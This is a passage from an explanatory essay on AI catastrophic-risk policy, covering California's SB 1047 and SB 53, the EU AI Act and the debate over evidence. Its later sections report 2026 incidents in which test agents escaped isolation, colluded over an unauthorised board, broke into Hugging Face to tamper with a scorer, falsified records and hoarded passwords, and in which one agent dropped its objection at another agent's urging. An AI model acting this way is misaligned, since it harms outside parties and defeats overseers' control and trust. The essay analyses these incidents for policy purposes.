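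Wiener had a stronger reply to the claim that his bill neglected present harms. California's legislators vote on bills one at a time, and they had begun the session with more than 50 about AI. He listed nine that dealt with deepfakes, election advertising, automated decisions and similar matters, and noted that some of the companies opposing his bill also opposed bills on present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before he decided on SB 1047. Actual laws are better evidence against the distraction argument than survey ratings, but they are not conclusive, since legislators might have passed even more without SB 1047.

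On the missing standards, he pointed out that NIST had already published a detailed draft, and wrote that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act. That is an exaggeration, since governments often legislate after standards have settled. But they can act earlier by requiring reasonable care, as they do of doctors, and letting the details develop.

Supporters also included Yoshua Bengio. In Fortune, Bengio (2024) called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" that would encourage safety research.

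### Newsom's veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he did not call the risks behind the bill hypothetical (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a study of how their abilities were developing and where they might lead.

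That standard differs from Lofgren's because a trajectory analysis can support a forecast of something that has not happened, just as measurements of a rising river can justify an evacuation before the flood. But Newsom also praised efforts against "demonstrable risks" and laws against "specific, known risks", which suggests a preference for addressing harms that are already evident. He did not explain how much evidence of a future danger would be enough.

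His main practical objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones, he wrote, might "emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so the law could create a false sense of security. This argument relies on a danger that had not been observed. It may well be right, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than to leave the largest ones unregulated.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for important decisions. That test is sensible for an AI that approves loans or reads medical scans, but it works less well for a general chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen, because nobody would have classed the conversation as a high-risk setting beforehand.

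Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener hoped for safeguards "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom announced he would work with Li and other experts on the analysis he had asked for.

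### A report on how to get the evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They examined what counts as evidence and how a government could get more of it, without endorsing or opposing a particular bill.

They argued that evidence includes forecasts based on sound technical analysis and historical experience, as well as harms that have already happened. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city without seeing it happen. People still dispute how an AI takeover would happen, so the example fits that risk poorly. It fits AI-assisted cyberattacks better, because testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits software weaknesses.

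The report also drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which knew much more about the dangers of smoking than it told the public. AI companies similarly know more about their models than legislators do. Li and her colleagues therefore recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers be free to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents.

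This meant that legislators, who had argued in 2024 over whether there was enough evidence for a law, could now ask whether a law would produce the evidence they lacked. A person who thinks catastrophe unlikely can support such a law, because the reports might prove them right.

### SB 53 and foreseeable harm

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve one of these:

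- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

Foreseeability is a familiar idea in law, and it does not require that such an incident has happened before. A theatre owner who locks the fire exits can foresee deaths in a fire, even if the theatre has never burned. A risk can therefore be hypothetical, in the strict sense of unobserved, and still fall under the law.

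Requiring a risk to be foreseeable does not set a minimum probability. The word "material" excludes trivial risks, but the law leaves open whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 deaths is trivial. Two companies could therefore assess the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's threshold for harm is also lower than those in the debate about extinction. It is closer to the 50 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI incidents, and the median expert on the Institute's panel thought such an incident more likely than not by the end of 2050. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is far-fetched can therefore still see good reason for SB 53.

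The law requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law does not forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not require the yearly audits that SB 1047 would have. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have required them to have that ability. These lighter duties are easier to justify on uncertain evidence because less is lost if the danger turns out to be small.

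SB 53 narrowed incident reporting in a way that fits badly with the aim of gathering evidence. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents, such as the theft of a model, that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators limited some categories of reportable incident in SB 53 to those that "actually result in harm". They kept a category for models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, but companies will not have to report every theft or loss of control that ends without injury.

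Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of disaster happens once in twenty years on average, with fifty near misses for each disaster. If companies report only the disasters, the government has about a 5% chance of receiving a report in a given year. If they report near misses too, it will receive about two or three reports a year and has a better than 90% chance of receiving at least one. Most of these reports may turn out to be unimportant, and companies would have to spend time on them. But near misses are among the few sources of evidence available before a catastrophe.

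### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread widely as other companies build on the model. As in California, a foreseeable harm counts even if nobody has observed it.

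| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 | In force since 2024 |
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Computation used in training | Above 10^26 operations, and over $100 million | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
| Size of the harm | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No fixed number |
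| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Assess and reduce the risk |

The European definition is broader because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A regulator could apply it to large-scale discrimination as well as to a biological attack, so Europeans had less reason to choose between present and future harms. It is also vaguer, because counting deaths or dollars of damage cannot settle whether an effect on society is "significant".

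In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They may give numbers, a range of probabilities or a description such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached.

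Europe thus asks companies for the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to guide policy. These estimates are easier to defend than a general p(doom) because each concerns a particular model and a particular kind of harm, and the company has to explain how it reached its answer. But the company has an interest in the answer, and if it is allowed to write only "unlikely", readers face the same difficulty as with the International AI Safety Report.

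### Evidence-based policy and its critics

Soon after the California report, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and nineteen other researchers, including Li, Narayanan, Chayes and Cuéllar, published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in Science. They argued that governments should base AI policy on evidence and design policies that produce more of it. For example, governments could encourage companies to evaluate models before release, protect independent researchers who look for flaws, and monitor the harm models do in use.

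Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned about such language earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence should guide policy, but think that demanding a lot of it before passing any law leads governments to neglect some dangers. The companies with the most information choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A danger may therefore lack evidence because nobody has been able to look for it properly.

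Calls for more evidence about AI have been compared with the campaigns in which tobacco and fossil fuel companies stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison shows how such calls can be abused, but not that everyone who makes them is stalling. The evidence on smoking was also already much stronger than the evidence on AI takeover is now. However, someone who always blames missing evidence on secrecy or poor research can never learn that a risk is small.

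Casper and his two colleagues partly avoid this problem by distinguishing rules that restrict what companies may build or release from rules that only make them keep records, report incidents or let outsiders examine their models. They argue for starting with the second kind and propose fifteen such goals for governments. Their position on these measures is close to that of Bommasani's group, and both groups would probably find SB 53 easier to support than a ban.

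The two groups differ more about the period before the evidence arrives. Bommasani's group emphasises building better evidence so that governments can choose well, whereas Casper's group emphasises what can go wrong while they wait. This is the evidence dilemma again, and whether to wait depends on how much of a burden the rule imposes. An incident report takes a company a few days of work, while a ban on a useful model may cost billions of dollars.

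## What the 2026 incidents showed about risks once called hypothetical

Some evidence emerged while researchers and legislators were still arguing about how long to wait for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Such attacks were no longer hypothetical, but people disagreed about what they implied for larger dangers.

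### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before July. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and helped each other cheat. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 previously unsolved ones.

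Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

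The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported instead that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass their test. But the investigators found that the agents had needed only four hours to work out a general way to cheat. The agents then reasoned that the scorer might reject their answers if it detected the cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

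The investigators inferred these aims from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which is useful evidence but may not show everything that influenced an action. More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, though the falsified records the investigators saw were small tests that a reader could easily spot. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent told it to.

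The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected, and none of the published accounts mentions an injury.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The first unauthorised message dated from 12 May, almost ten weeks earlier, and an internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

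Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) adds that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, and that people had disabled some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. One company's carelessness therefore can't fully explain the incidents, though a habit that the companies share might.

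### A list of things never observed

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis named three phenomena that the case for an AI catastrophe requires and that nobody had ever observed: sustained recursive self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness" and "intractable lethal misalignment". He concluded that governments should concentrate on harms people can already see, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

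No one has yet observed sustained recursive self-improvement. El Louadi had stressed that human researchers devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. In December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the most advanced models were writing their own internal code. Writing code is only part of AI research. In the November post that Common Dreams covered, Alexandr Wang of Meta still described automated AI research as something forthcoming models could do.

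The July agents showed at least the beginnings of strategic awareness, if the term means understanding one's situation and planning around it. They divided up the work, reasoned about how they would be scored, and recruited other agents to end their runs early so that the group could learn from the results. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect information, passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small real example of MIRI's prediction that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources. But the agents got in each other's way, and the investigators report no plans beyond the test and how to beat it.

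The agents were clearly misaligned, since they pursued goals that OpenAI did not intend. But nobody died, and there is some evidence that the problem is tractable. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure in the same test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is encouraging, although OpenAI has an interest in the result. It shows that outside controls can restrain a model, not that training has given it better aims.

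Waiting to observe "lethal" misalignment before acting is also a poor policy, because people will already have died by then. El Louadi's paper treats unobserved risks as a distraction, as if "hypothetical" meant "not worth acting on". A government that followed this advice in December 2025 would have had no reason to prepare for agents attacking outside companies, which happened within eight months.

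El Louadi also noted that language models flatter their users, and took this as a sign of too much deference rather than a drive for power. The July agents also deferred, but to each other, and an agent that drops its objections when another agent tells it to is not much safer than one that never had any.

The incident was still far from a catastrophe. It also wasn't a loss of control as the International AI Safety Report uses the term, because OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the main model's weights. RAND thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and the July agents had only part of one, the ability to deceive people and avoid detection. They had no aim of killing anyone, controlled no weapons or factories, and could not have kept running without people.

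### How far a precursor should move an estimate

Before a seal failed and the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers had found heat damage to the same kind of seal on earlier flights that landed safely. The damage was a precursor event because it shared part of the causal path to the disaster. But people could read it as a sign that the seals would one day fail or as proof that they could take some damage and still hold.

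Bayes' theorem shows what the two readings disagree about. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if AI will cause a catastrophe, divided by its probability if AI will not. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% has odds of 5 to 95. If an incident like the one in July was twice as likely in the catastrophic case, the odds become 10 to 95, or about 9.5%. If it was only 1.1 times as likely, they become 5.5 to 95, or about 5.5%.

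| Estimate before the incident | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 99.5% |

People who cite a correct prediction as evidence for the catastrophic view also need to show that the incident was much less likely under the opposite view. If the incident had an 88% chance under the catastrophic view and an 80% chance under the opposite view, the ratio of the two is only 1.1. If it had a 44% chance under the opposite view, the ratio is 2.

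The table also shows why the July incident did not bring the two sides together. A sceptic at 0.1% and a pessimist at 95% can agree that the ratio is 2 and still end up about 97 percentage points apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the sceptics in effect gave a ratio of about 10 to a possible finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July agents acquired access and passwords, but the published accounts do not describe them copying their own weights or surviving a shutdown.

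Several incidents are weaker evidence than they seem if they have a common cause. Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by eight and raise a probability of 5% to about 30%. But the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened in tests with some safeguards disabled. Someone who has learned from the first incident that such tests can go wrong learns less from the others.

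El Louadi argued that sixty years without the three phenomena demanded "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". But for most of those years no machine could have shown them, so the update should be small. Anyone who updates this way must also raise their estimate when a precursor appears.

A precursor can also change the risk itself, because people respond to it. If the July incident raised someone's estimate from 5% to 9.5%, and she then judged that the response had cut the danger by a third, her estimate would fall to about 6.3%. OpenAI says it has improved the isolation of its tests, required monitoring of its most capable models and temporarily paused some training. Carlsmith hoped that small failures would lead to this kind of repair, while Soares expected people to waste such warnings. The response in the first months gives some support to Carlsmith's hope, but it doesn't show whether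 the repairs will last.

### Warning shot or badly run test

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July, sees it as a clear sign that AI can already escape human control and take dangerous actions that could lead to humanity's disempowerment or death. He fears that AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to align it.

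OpenAI's findings offer some support for his view. The company found that unauthorised communication and complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. If more training and more ability make such behaviour worse by default, a more capable model might do much more damage. But "escape" is too strong a word for July, when the agents remained on computers that OpenAI could switch off. People were also already disputing the step from breaking into a company to ending civilisation, and the incident provides little evidence about it.

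A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal gives a less alarming interpretation of the incidents. Its two writers, longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment who say they have no special knowledge of AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, so the models learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a "poorly secured sandbox", with its standard safeguards switched off. Yann LeCun similarly attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

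This account of the causes largely matches OpenAI's, and most of it seems right, but it is less reassuring than the writers suggest. Its claim that training rewards whatever succeeds, including methods nobody wanted, is also a premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A system doesn't need volition to be dangerous, as MIRI's example of the chess program shows, and the writers themselves accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

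They also call misalignment an incoherent concept, because people describe a model as misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it cheats instead of following its instructions. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but it no longer applies if misalignment means pursuing goals the developers did not intend, because a model that helps a terrorist as asked would then count as a case of misuse.

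The essay's best argument is that every high-profile incident involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits. It compares these tests to test flights, in which engineers learn how a prototype fails before anyone sells it. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, accounted for about 5% of the activity in July, but it was running without the safeguards that customers get. The essay's claim therefore still holds, and it is a good reason not to infer that ordinary users' chatbots will start attacking companies.

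The July test affected Hugging Face, which had no part in it. Developers have to run every new model before it has its full set of safeguards. If the AI Futures Project is right that the most dangerous use of AI will be inside the companies developing it, the conditions of that test matter more than those of a finished product.

Poor security is evidence about the risk, because a catastrophe would probably require people to be careless. Suppose there is an even chance that AI companies are careful, and that the risk of a catastrophe is 1% if they are and 9% if they aren't, or 5% overall. Suppose also that an incident like the one in July has a 30% chance of happening if the companies are careful and a 90% chance if they are careless. After one happens, the probability that they are careless rises to 75%, and the overall risk to 7%. The incident in this example provides no evidence about the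 AI systems themselves, but its likelihood ratio for a catastrophe is still about 1.4.

These numbers are invented, but they make a ratio as low as 1.1 harder to defend. A ratio of ten is still harder to defend, because impossible tasks and missing safeguards would have made an incident likely even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

The essay favours a focus on catastrophes short of extinction, especially those in which humans misuse AI. It notes that RAND's study allowed that an AI might secretly take over enough industry to produce powerful greenhouse gases, but not that it might build more warheads. This inconsistency could equally mean that RAND underestimated the nuclear danger. The July incident also supports the concern about misuse, because OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and criminals could use them deliberately.

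### What politicians and scientists asked for

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry needed to slow down. Veiga reports his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Unlike most forecasts of catastrophe, this one has a date, but it is conditional. If nothing happens by September 2027, people could still argue over whether the forecast was wrong or the safeguards worked.

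President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, although he accepted that some regulation was necessary. According to Standart, he called the warnings of an AI apocalypse a hoax, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called such scenarios irresponsible and unscientific. Huang has a point about extinction, because nobody has a tested theory of how it would happen, but this doesn't weaken the case for better containment of AI agents, whose break-ins were on record. Both Huang and Amodei lead companies whose income depends on how fast AI develops.

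Later that month the heads of six companies, including Huang and Amodei, signed an accord with Trump. AP reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House had given the developers of the most advanced models until the end of the year to hire external auditors.

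About 400 scientists in 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the request that most closely fits the evidence from July. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that on 13 October they asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep new models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. OpenAI had tested its own isolated environment and believed it was secure, which is a good argument for independent checks.

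LeCun did not sign, but someone who blames the incidents on bad engineering has a strong reason to want engineering standards. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that its existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

METR had asked for something similar on a smaller scale. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. Independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. The terms of an investigation also matter. The agreed scope of METR's own inquiry at OpenAI left out how effective the safeguards were and how far the security breach extended, so the investigators could say a lot about the agents' "motives" but very little about how well OpenAI had protected others from them.

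The bill to ban superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September addresses a danger that no one has yet observed. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had safety rules in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also proposes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The July incident adds only a little to the case for a permanent ban, which still rests mainly on arguments about what a far more capable system would do. It adds more to the case for a temporary pause, because it showed that a leading company could not reliably contain the systems it already had.

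Congress moved slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed Sanders's planned ban, a "kill switch" bill from Senator John Kennedy and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley, and found no date for a vote on any of them. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026).

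In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. House members from both parties then formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to look into what causes AI malfunctions and to inform Congress's response.

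By 4 December three more detailed proposals were on the table. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve |
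| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it releases a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of them had become law, and a Republican alternative was pending. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, says that House Republicans hoped to pass their bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The bill would give $100 million a year to a centre for testing AI and developing safety rules.

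AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, so he may veto stricter bills. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

The draft SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, has one Republican sponsor. The government's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Amodei's warning of six months to a year is right, those measures would come too late.
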